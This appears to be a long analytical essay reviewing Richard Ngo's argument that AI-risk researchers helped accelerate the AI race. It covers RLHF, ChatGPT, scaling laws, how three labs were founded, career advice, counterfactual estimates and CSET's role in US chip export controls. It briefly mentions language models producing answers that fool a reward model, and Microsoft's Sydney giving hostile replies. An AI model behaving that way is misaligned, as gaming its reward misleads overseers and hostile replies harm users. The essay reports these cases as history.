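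Ngo thinks researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to accept almost any project as alignment research if someone could describe a way it might help. He draws on published papers, his own memories, conversations with colleagues, and two books, Mallaby's biography of Hassabis and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. This is good evidence of what the researchers built but weaker evidence of why, because he often sets aside the reasons they gave and looks for fear or ambition instead. He includes himself in the criticism, saying that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing, he also found that he had once voted down a post because he was scared it would alienate the company.

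### Training with human feedback

A newly trained language model has learned only to predict text. If someone asks it a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions of the same kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns it into something that tries to give the answer people want. As *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it, the method has three parts:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
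2. People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. It usually treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. A lead of two points means an 88% chance.
3. The language model writes new answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores. A penalty usually keeps it close to the model from the first step, so that it doesn't drift into strange answers that fool the reward model.

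The method began as alignment research. People often can't write down exactly what they want from a machine, but they can recognise it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), people compared short clips of an AI system playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. The system learned from feedback on less than 1% of its actions, and a person could teach it a new behaviour in about an hour. The team included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg and came from both OpenAI and DeepMind, which had been bidding for the same researchers eighteen months earlier.

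Paul Christiano, who led the work, didn't expect RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, because people would sometimes reward answers that looked good but weren't. He wanted to move on to methods that help people judge work they can't easily check, such as debate between AI systems. Most of those methods also train a model on costly human judgments, so he saw RLHF as the first thing to get working.

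The method took a while to work on language. A prototype in 2017 wasn't promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, liked the team's follow-up paper on summarising text. He was pleased that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and that they had measured how much.

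By 2022, OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions more reliably than GPT-3. OpenAI's testers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### What it added to ChatGPT

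ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a project to let OpenAI's models look things up on the internet. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was working on it by 2021. Ngo recalls Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could check facts. The argument helped attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Leo Gao, who was at OpenAI but didn't work on the project, says he told everyone involved that the argument was bad.

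A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT had the same question-and-answer format as WebGPT and was also trained with human feedback, but it left out the browsing, which was unreliable. Two months after ChatGPT's release, the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

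In January 2023, as that growth was becoming clear, Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought OpenAI could have got nearly the same effect by training a model on good examples of conversation. He believed ChatGPT took off mainly because it gave ordinary people an easy way to talk to a model that was much better than they had realised. He later guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

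Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, which made the increase 2–5%.

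They ended up closer than they had started. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, AGI would come one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. He gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which would put its own share at four to eight weeks or more. Neither man had much to base these numbers on, but it is striking that even the critic was talking about months rather than years. Habryka worried more that Microsoft and Google had joined the race, since he thought them less careful than the existing labs and harder to regulate. (Later in 2023 he closed the Lightcone offices, a workspace for the AI risk community, partly because of similar worries about the labs.)

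Most of their disagreement was about how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF. There are a few pieces of evidence, and all of them have problems:

- In late 2022 OpenAI offered two similar models through its programming service. It had trained one to imitate highly rated answers and the other with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was better, but only modestly. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two.
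- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. Habryka took it as an example of a chatbot without RLHF, and called it economically unviable. He was relying on a guess by Gwern about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.
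- Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano. He takes the larger model to have had training on human examples, but according to Ouyang and colleagues only InstructGPT had learned from their human data. The comparison therefore shows that human data helped a great deal, and not that RLHF was the only good way to use it. The testers' preferences may also flatter a model that had trained on their judgments.

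One reader suggested that RLHF may do only a little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent its bad ones, which would explain most of this. The gain would then look small on a benchmark that averages over ordinary questions, but large to a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot. Hassabis's experience at DeepMind supports this explanation. He had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

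Habryka therefore seems to be right that RLHF mattered commercially. It is harder to say how long the labs would have gone without it. Christiano thought Schulman would have done RLHF, or something equally good, anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, so he was a poor example of what other people would have done.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Research on human feedback gave OpenAI a reason to build larger models, because small ones weren't capable enough to benefit from it. Irving told Mallaby that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". In 2019, Amodei told Hao he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Mallaby names Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling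 up GPT-2.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., January 2020) showed how much language models would improve if they were made larger. The researchers trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. Loss fell along a power law as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, as long as neither of the other two limited the model. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the exact shape of the network had little effect on loss.

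For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, the paper found that loss was proportional to N^−0.076. The exponent looks tiny, but it means that each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 16%. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, so the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower. The paper also found that larger models learn more from each example. The best way to use a fixed amount of compute was to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of data and stop well before it had finished improving. (Researchers at DeepMind later found that this advice gave too much weight to size and too little to data.)

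"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" made a large model a much safer investment. A lab could train a few small models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss of a model that cost a hundred times as much. The paper doesn't show that a lower loss leads to any particular skill. GPT-3 demonstrated that the gain was useful a few months later, when it performed many tasks after seeing only a few examples.

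Kaplan and McCandlish led the scaling research, and Amodei and Tom Brown were among their eight co-authors. All four later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei also led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs. Ngo's understanding is that Amodei thought better safety research needed more capable models, and that he wanted OpenAI to have a larger lead over China.

Ngo thinks the scaling paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible. Two more recent papers credit scaling laws with a broader influence. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) says they played a major role in the AI revolution because they let people predict how a model would improve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) says they have substantially guided progress. But both papers describe a whole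 line of research rather than the scaling paper alone, and GPT-3 would have attracted imitators even if OpenAI had not published the curves.

OpenAI may have hesitated to publish the paper. Ngo criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back even a paper this useful to competitors. One commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed its publication. Ngo then retracted the criticism. If these accounts are right, some of the people involved knew that the result could speed up their rivals, but they only delayed its publication for a short time.

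### How language models reached DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind had paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Hassabis and its other senior scientists expected intelligence to come from agents that learned by acting in an environment, and a secretive team was building a huge virtual world where agents would hunt and eat each other. When Irving arrived from OpenAI, he told his new colleagues to catch up. According to Mallaby, Irving knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times as large as GPT-2, but he couldn't say so explicitly. He disagreed with Hassabis's view that language meant little without experience of the world, arguing that people had already put their experience into words.

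In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which later helped DeepMind build Gemini. This is one of the clearest cases of an alignment researcher strengthening a frontier lab. But DeepMind could hardly have ignored GPT-3, which also came out in 2020, so Irving probably sped up its work on language models by only months.

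Some safety researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that this was their real reason for favoring language models, because they then applied reinforcement learning to them. That seems too harsh, since a model trained on human writing and then with some reinforcement learning is still very different from an agent that has learned everything from rewards, and someone could sincerely prefer the former.

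Anthropic's research and product were closely connected from the start. Its first paper proposed using a general-purpose assistant to study alignment. No such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic built one, and it later developed into Claude. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had each trained a chatbot with human feedback, and people who cared about alignment had done much of the work at all three. When one of them reasoned that somebody else would do the work anyway, that other person was often a member of the same small community.

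### Careers

People as well as ideas went from the AI risk community to the labs. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, has run a job board that sent its readers to OpenAI and Anthropic. After ChatGPT's release, Remmelt Ellen, who later attacked Anthropic's founders as "moderate accelerationists", complained to 80,000 Hours staff about the listings. On a board of jobs "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, he found positions for IT support workers, product managers, prompt engineers and software engineers, many with no obvious connection to safety. Nine months later, he wrote that 80,000 Hours had removed one of the listings he had flagged because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement.

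Ellen's strongest point was that a reader who trusted 80,000 Hours would see Anthropic described as a safety and research company, click through and apply, with no warning that some people in the field thought the company was making things worse. Someone who replied to him defended hiring worried people even for roles with little power, arguing that they could keep track of what a lab was doing and speak out if it became reckless. The same person thought that colleagues might take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch with someone who was afraid of it.

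DeepMind offers some evidence for this. A former member of its communications and policy staff recalls that around 2018, the company advised researchers who were asked about the risk of extinction to dismiss it as science fiction and talk about health or climate instead. People inside the company lobbied for months before this changed. The arrival of safety researchers helped, including Irving, who also pushed DeepMind into language models.

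The share of safety-minded people at the labs who work on safety is hard to estimate. One commenter on Ngo's essay said that 90% of Anthropic's people work on capabilities, but this was a passing remark rather than a count. Anthropic's Samuel Marks agrees that the company already has many capabilities staff who care about safety, and concludes that one more would have little influence.

Marks's career advice in 2026 is far more cautious than the old job board was. He thinks people who want to improve the world are very unlikely to do the most good by speeding up their favourite AI company. He recommends working at outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, at government institutes that test AI, or on the labs' own safety teams. He also warns that a lab's staff may exaggerate the good an applicant would do there, and suggests talking to someone thoughtful who doesn't work at a lab.

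But research groups outside the labs have been at a disadvantage. Jan Kulveit, of an AI alignment research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem, but published none of them. He thinks publishing might have helped the group grow and made its members richer and better known. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding has since improved.

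### The defence of the research

Christiano's main defence is that researchers can't learn much about hard problems until they have solved the easy ones. Before anyone had built RLHF, a warning about how it might eventually fail was only speculation, and few people in machine learning would listen. Marks adds that a simple method like RLHF gives researchers a scientific baseline. If a lab tried debate first and it worked, nobody could tell whether the debate had helped or whether the model had just benefited from the human judgments that came with it.

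Ngo replies that the promised next step mostly never came. The labs improved RLHF, and Anthropic increasingly replaced human judgments with AI judgments, but they didn't develop a principled way for people to check systems more capable than themselves. Christiano has conceded part of this. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. That weakens the case for starting early, since researchers had to wait for larger models anyway, while companies could release products without waiting for them.

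The research has probably made today's models safer. Marks points out that the models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that people can read much of their reasoning, and that they are useful for investigating other models. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of this to luck. *Safetywashing* tested a range of safety benchmarks and found that scores on about half of them, including measures of human preference, closely tracked general capability. A lab can therefore improve its scores on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model, which makes it hard to tell how much the safety research contributed.

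Christiano also argued that slowing down early could be dangerous. If labs had avoided RLHF, he said, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more sudden once they realized what it could do. Researchers call this stock of easy, unused improvements an overhang. One commenter argued that reducing the overhang could matter even if early work brings AGI closer, because the world would have fewer chips at that point. On this view, AI would spend more time in the dangerous range before becoming superhuman, the period when safety research is most useful.

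The argument is reasonable for any one improvement. But Ngo objects that people in the community have used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, higher investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would still hold AI back. Altman told him that faster progress would help prevent an overhang of compute. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would produce that compute.

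Marks accepts much of Ngo's history and says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano. He compares himself to an engineer who works on aiming weapons, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that his work will also make the army more effective. His test is whether he would be glad for every AI company to have his results. He has recently published less of his research, sometimes because it reveals how Anthropic trains its models or makes them more valuable to sell, and he admits that this may be a bad sign.

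## Whether the race would have happened anyway

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT alone brought AGI forward differed by weeks or months. Guesses about how much the whole AI risk community, which helped found and staff three labs, sped it up range from almost nothing to more than a decade. People are also answering different questions, since the community may have changed when powerful AI arrives, how many companies compete to build it, or how much those companies care about safety.

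These effects can point in different directions. Anthropic became another competitor, but its staff worry about catastrophe more than most people in the industry. It delayed the chatbot boom a little by holding Claude back in 2022, and later advanced the frontier. Suppose that, without the community, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had started competing over chatbots in 2027 instead of 2023. AGI would probably come later and the number of competitors might be about the same, but the people in charge might never have thought about human extinction.

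### Causes that owed little to the community

The current wave of AI began in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a photo-labelling contest, by a wide margin. Its makers trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games, and they weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe. Google had started its deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Facebook opened a lab in 2013. Both companies wanted better search, advertising, translation and photo sorting. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, ChatGPT and Claude.

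Other companies were building larger language models. In February 2020, three months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-2. Google had a chatbot called Meena by January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, by 2021, but did not release either to the general public. So large language models and chatbots would almost certainly have existed without the community. The evidence that they would have appeared as soon is weaker. Microsoft was using an approach that GPT-2 had helped to establish, and had invested in OpenAI the year before, while Google rushed to release a chatbot only after ChatGPT came out.

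The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that the costly race to scale could only have started at OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. *What just happened?*, though harsh about the labs, disagrees, arguing that Hao doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the long-run tendency of chips to pack in more components, which has made computing much cheaper. If the price of training a given model keeps falling, somebody will eventually train it, even without a billionaire backer.

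But cheaper chips are partly a result of the race. After ChatGPT, demand from AI companies led Nvidia and its suppliers to spend far more on designing chips and expanding production. Without that demand, chips would still have improved, but probably more slowly.

### What is harder to explain without it

Money for AGI was scarce in the early 2010s. Hassabis would have tried to build it even if he had never met anyone from the community, but DeepMind nearly missed payroll even with the investors it had. Without those investors, the company might have failed, and its founders might have joined Google as employees.

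The large bet on scaling is also hard to explain by ordinary commercial motives. Google had more chips than OpenAI and had invented the transformer, yet it didn't make the bet first. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document around 2018 arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that enough computing power would get simple methods most of the way to AGI. In 2019 the safety researcher Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team, on similar grounds, that AGI might be about six years away. Apart from Legg, almost nobody at DeepMind was sympathetic. So belief in scaling was unusually common among people who worried about AGI, though it wasn't confined to them, since GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever.

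The Amodeis gave safety as a reason for leaving OpenAI, whereas start-ups often split over money or power. The name of Sutskever's next company, Safe Superintelligence, which he founded in 2024, suggests that safety was a reason for his departure too. Of the three large labs, Anthropic most clearly owes its existence to the AI risk community. Without that community, it would have had neither its founders nor its first lead investor, and it is hard to imagine that a similar company would have existed.

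It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would have existed anyway. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks it probably wouldn't have without Bostrom, the Future of Life Institute and others who were warning about AI at the time. That is plausible, since Altman and Musk were both reacting to those warnings. But they were also reacting to Google, and they could raise money easily.

The labs' histories are also linked. If DeepMind had run out of money in 2012, Musk and Altman would have had less reason to fear Google in 2015, and without OpenAI there would have been no unhappy employees to found Anthropic. A small early contribution could therefore have had a large effect, or none if Google Brain had grown into the same threat by itself.

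This chain makes each step easy to excuse. Someone founding Anthropic in 2021 could truthfully say that the race was already under way. But Amodei had helped start it at OpenAI, and *What just happened?* calls this a blind spot in Anthropic's account of itself.

### An imagined history

*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman and nobody took AGI seriously. The 2012 breakthrough and the transformer still happen. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs do most of the work. Cloud providers sell early language models as dull office infrastructure, and the public doesn't notice them until 2025.

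Without the community, nobody talks about general intelligence, so nobody bets on training much larger models until well into the 2020s. By then hardware is much better, and a model of GPT-4's size costs millions of dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. Companies catch up quickly and hand much of their work to the models. They treat each accident as a fault to patch, and by the time safety seems urgent it is probably too late. The community's absence delays powerful AI at first, but most of the delay is gone by 2027.

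The essay says that its story isn't evidence. The story is useful for countering the assumption that a world without the community would be just like the real one but with more time. But the quick catch-up in the story depends on a lucky accident. During the pandemic, European regulators press ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, into licensing its technology to several other firms. Chip production can then expand rapidly just when the labs need it. Without that accident, AI development that started late might have stayed behind the real timeline for years.

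### The Lightcone offices

From August 2021, the team behind LessWrong ran offices in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. About 500 to 600 people used them, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. In January 2023, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told the members that the offices would close in March.

Habryka explained that he could no longer justify helping the community grow, because he thought it too likely that the community was harming the world. The collapse of FTX two months earlier had shaken his trust, but his doubts had begun before that. The previous October he had written that one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to excite people about AGI and make them want to race towards it. It also seemed to him that people worried about AGI were responsible for a very substantial share of the progress.

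In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), he wrote that the community had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain. He thought the effect on when AGI would arrive was probably large.

Pace had practical reasons too, such as the strain of running two sites, but he also objected to where the community's resources were going. FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic had been among the main beneficiaries, while groups he trusted more, such as MIRI, had closed or lacked support. In the discussion that followed, Lightcone's side said that much of what the offices did was lead people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

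One reader accepted the claim about Anthropic but not the rest. As far as he knew, the evidence on OpenAI was that important people had talked at the community's events, which is very different from showing that OpenAI wouldn't otherwise exist. The case for DeepMind seemed equally weak to him. He also wondered how this related to an office where people mostly thought that speeding up AI was bad. Emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit have since strengthened the case on OpenAI by showing that its founders used the community's arguments, though it's still unclear what they would have done without those arguments.

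Another reader asked whether "quite large" meant 6 to 48 months or more than a decade. Somebody answered that the expected speedup was about five years. Another reply gave only about a 3% chance that people close to the community had brought AGI forward by more than ten years, because computing was getting so cheap that someone would have tried the same things within a decade. None of these figures came with a calculation. Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT was only eight to sixteen weeks, so a speedup of years would have to come mostly from the founding of the labs and the early bet on scaling.

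Some people agreed that the community had been influential but thought its influence was good. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, called the influence remarkable and offered congratulations. A LessWrong commenter who had lowered his estimate of the chance of disaster from 80% to between 1% and 10% concluded that the community's effect had been large and good.

### Which benefits to count

The dispute resumed in March 2026, when Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving published *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Capacity building means drawing people into a field and training them. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and she argued that capacity building was still badly underrated. She accepted that some of this work does harm but thought the good had outweighed the harm.

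A commenter replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, products of capacity building. He wasn't sure they should count, but if they did, capacity building had probably done much more harm than good so far. Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious. He said that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly. The community has a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons, and people now turn to it when they want to know what to do. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

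Bergal agreed with most of that. She doubted that a world with slower AI progress would have used the extra time well, because without the movement it would have understood the danger less. She also expected new recruits to speed up AI much less than earlier ones had, because so many other people and so much other money are now involved.

Her last point fits a common explanation of the community's early influence, that its members did a small share of all AI research but a large share of the research by people who took AGI seriously. Now that every large lab takes AGI seriously, one more worried person makes less difference. The objection is that many researchers talk about AGI today only because it has become respectable. The ones who think hard about what comes next may still set the direction for the rest, and people who fear AGI do a lot of that thinking.

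Another commenter defended training programmes with an invented example in which 10,000 people work on AI capabilities, 1,000 work on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities workers to safety workers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This ratio is the right measure if AGI takes a fixed amount of work, W, and all workers are equally productive. With C people on capabilities, AGI arrives after W/C years, and S safety researchers will have done SW/C years of work by then. In the example, AGI comes about 5% sooner, but safety researchers get 43% more done before it arrives. The real mix of recruits is better than half and half. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, reports about eight former trainees in safety jobs for each one in capabilities.

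The calculation works for ordinary recruits but not for founders, because one person who starts a frontier lab, or persuades a billionaire to pay for one, can cancel the benefit of many trainees. Habryka made a related point in the same exchange: he expects capacity building to do harm when it sends people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining personal power, and to do good when it puts them in jobs where they help others understand what is going on.

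The community's benefits, like its harms, should be counted only if they would not have happened anyway. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, one sceptic doubted that the community had made much difference even to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because companies have a commercial reason to understand their own products. If AI companies would have appeared without the community, some of their safety research might have too.

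How much credit the community can claim also depends on the alternative considered. Compared with a world where nobody worried about AI, it can claim everything it has done, including the research and the public warnings. If the alternative is that the same people worried but stayed out of the labs, it can claim only what came from taking part, which might include safety research on frontier models and the help that advocates get when the heads of AI companies admit the danger. This second comparison is much less favorable to the people who founded and funded labs, and it is closer to the choice they had.

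### A break-even calculation

This illustration uses made-up numbers. Suppose the community brought AGI forward by Y years, and its other work cut the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives by a fraction b. This is a net figure, so b is smaller if extra competitors made everyone less careful. Suppose also that each extra year of preparation would have cut the risk by a fraction g.

If R is the risk from an early AGI without the community's help, then the risk with the community is R(1 − b). Without it, AGI arrives Y years later and the risk is R(1 − g)^Y. The two are equal when

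b = 1 − (1 − g)^Y.

The break-even does not depend on R, so two people who put the danger at 5% and 50% can still agree on it. The table gives the smallest cut in risk that would make up for the lost time.

| AGI brought forward by | Each year cuts risk by 1% | by 5% | by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |
| 5 years | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 10 years | 10% | 40% | 80% |

Take a risk of 20%, a speedup of five years, and years that are worth 5% each. Waiting would have brought the risk down to about 15.5%, so the community comes out ahead only if it got the risk below that. If each year is worth 15%, it has to get the risk below 9%. (The calculation leaves out both the benefits of having AGI sooner and the years of life that people lose if a disaster comes sooner.)

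Much therefore depends on g, and *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes two views that imply very different values for it. On one view, which is also Anthropic's reason for building frontier models, safety progress usually requires more capable models, so extra years before those models exist help little. On the other view, researchers can make significant advances with weaker models and gain little from capabilities progress, so almost any extra year helps.

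The evidence is mixed. Researchers couldn't get useful results from human feedback on language until the models improved, which supports the first view. But if that view is right, the most valuable years are those when very capable models exist and people have time to study them. Building those models sooner gains a community nothing unless that period also gets longer, and a race tends to shorten it.

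Extra years also do little good if nobody uses them. Without the community, g might be close to zero, as Bergal suggests, and even a small b would be enough. If the same people had done safety research without starting labs, g would be higher, and b would include only the benefits of the labs.

### What evidence could narrow the dispute

Google's internal plans from 2018 to 2022 would probably be the most useful evidence. If Google had budgeted for a model as large as GPT-3 before it saw GPT-3, then OpenAI's bet on scaling probably brought the race forward by months. If Google started planning only afterwards, the bet could have brought it forward by years. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman made many of OpenAI's early emails public, but there is no comparable public record for Google. Notes from investors who turned DeepMind down would show how close it came to failing and whether anyone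 else was willing to fund it.

Surveys could help estimate the community's effect on careers. In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people, including employees of AI labs, what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four influences. The team was assessing its own grants, and it chose respondents who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work it valued. A similar survey of the engineers who train the labs' largest models would be more informative about the race.

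Better records could narrow the estimates of Y, perhaps to a range of a few years. They would help less with b and g, which concern the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Even if AGI arrives safely, we won't know whether the risk was 2% or 30%, or what it would have been in a slower world. Anyone who wants to defend a past decision can also imagine an alternative that turned out worse. *What just happened?* makes this criticism of the argument that early progress prevents an overhang of compute.

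## How safety-motivated analysts and funders shaped chip controls

The AI risk community most clearly affected the race between states through a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to launch in 2019. Within three years, several of the think tank's analysts were in the White House, designing the rules that cut China off from the most powerful AI chips. But intelligence agencies and China hawks in both parties also wanted controls, and they had worried about Chinese technology for much longer.

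### Why chips became the lever

A government that wants to slow another country's AI development can withhold few of the things that development requires. Researchers move, papers are public, and anyone can copy a program or a set of training data. Chips are easier to control because they have to be made, shipped and installed, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Officials can count them, at least in principle, and only a few firms can make good ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China in the AI race* (2023) called chips a key American advantage, since the most advanced ones are designed in the United States and built with allied countries' tools. The advantage looked even bigger to the many people in the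 AI risk community who believed in scaling, because if they were right, a shortage of chips would limit what a country could build.

The legal tools came from Donald Trump's first term. In 2019 his administration restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but suppliers kept selling it goods that had never passed through the United States. The next year the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made anywhere with American technology or know-how, allowing it to stop TSMC from selling to Huawei. Chris McGuire was then leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up. He recalls in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that he and his colleagues saw a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that Trump's officials had shown the government could use it.

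### What the October 2022 rules restricted

The Commerce Department published the rules on 7 October 2022. In outline, they did four things:

- Companies needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and the department would normally refuse. The limits covered Nvidia's two leading chips, the A100 and H100.
- Companies also needed licences to sell China the equipment for making advanced chips.
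- The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to companies in other countries.
- US citizens and green card holders could no longer support certain advanced chipmaking in China without permission, a provision that drew much of the early attention, according to Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*.

*Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) described the effect of the controls as depriving China of most of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. This was a new use for export controls, which had traditionally covered items with an identifiable connection to weapons. An AI chip can train a translation program as easily as a military one. *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, an interview with a former Commerce official, credits Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, with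 the first clear statement of the broader approach. In a speech three weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified chips that fell just outside the limits. The government banned those in October 2023 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in December 2024. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, a framework for AI chip sales worldwide.

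### Open Philanthropy's grants

The think tank was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy launched it with $55 million over five years, nearly twice what it had given OpenAI. Open Philanthropy later paid for the first Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It also supported the RAND Corporation, a much older research institute that advises the government.

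| Recipient | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million |
| CSET | January and August 2021 | $46.9 million |
| First Horizon fellows | January 2022 | $2.9 million |
| RAND | From April 2023 | At least $42 million |

CSET's total is about $101.9 million. Some reports give $97 million, apparently because they leave out an $8 million grant from January 2021. The RAND total includes $10 million for biosecurity work. The rest came in six gifts, from Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million in April 2023 to the $2.5 million listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. According to Granted AI, a database that draws on tax filings, Horizon has also received about $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation.

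Of the three organisations, which people often discuss together, only CSET had the time and the people to influence the design of the original rules. Open Philanthropy's listed gifts to RAND all came after October 2022, so they can't have helped to produce those rules, and the first Horizon fellows arrived too late to have had much to do with the design.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives reasons for the first grant that are in tension with Sullivan's speech. It argues that national security officials focus too much on technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents. It lists arms-race dynamics among the dangers of advanced AI and warns that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". Open Philanthropy hoped that well-informed advisers would make the government more careful,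 but worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too soon and lead to premature regulation.

The grant page doesn't propose chip controls. But one of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its staff and students for key roles in policymaking, and it achieved that very quickly.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute and later ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy thought him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. He also sat on the NSCAI. He held senior technology posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, then became head of RAND. In 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

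At CSET, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan had written reports calling for the United States and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By 2021 all three had also gone to the White House, and McGuire had joined the administration from the NSCAI. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government in working out possible policies.

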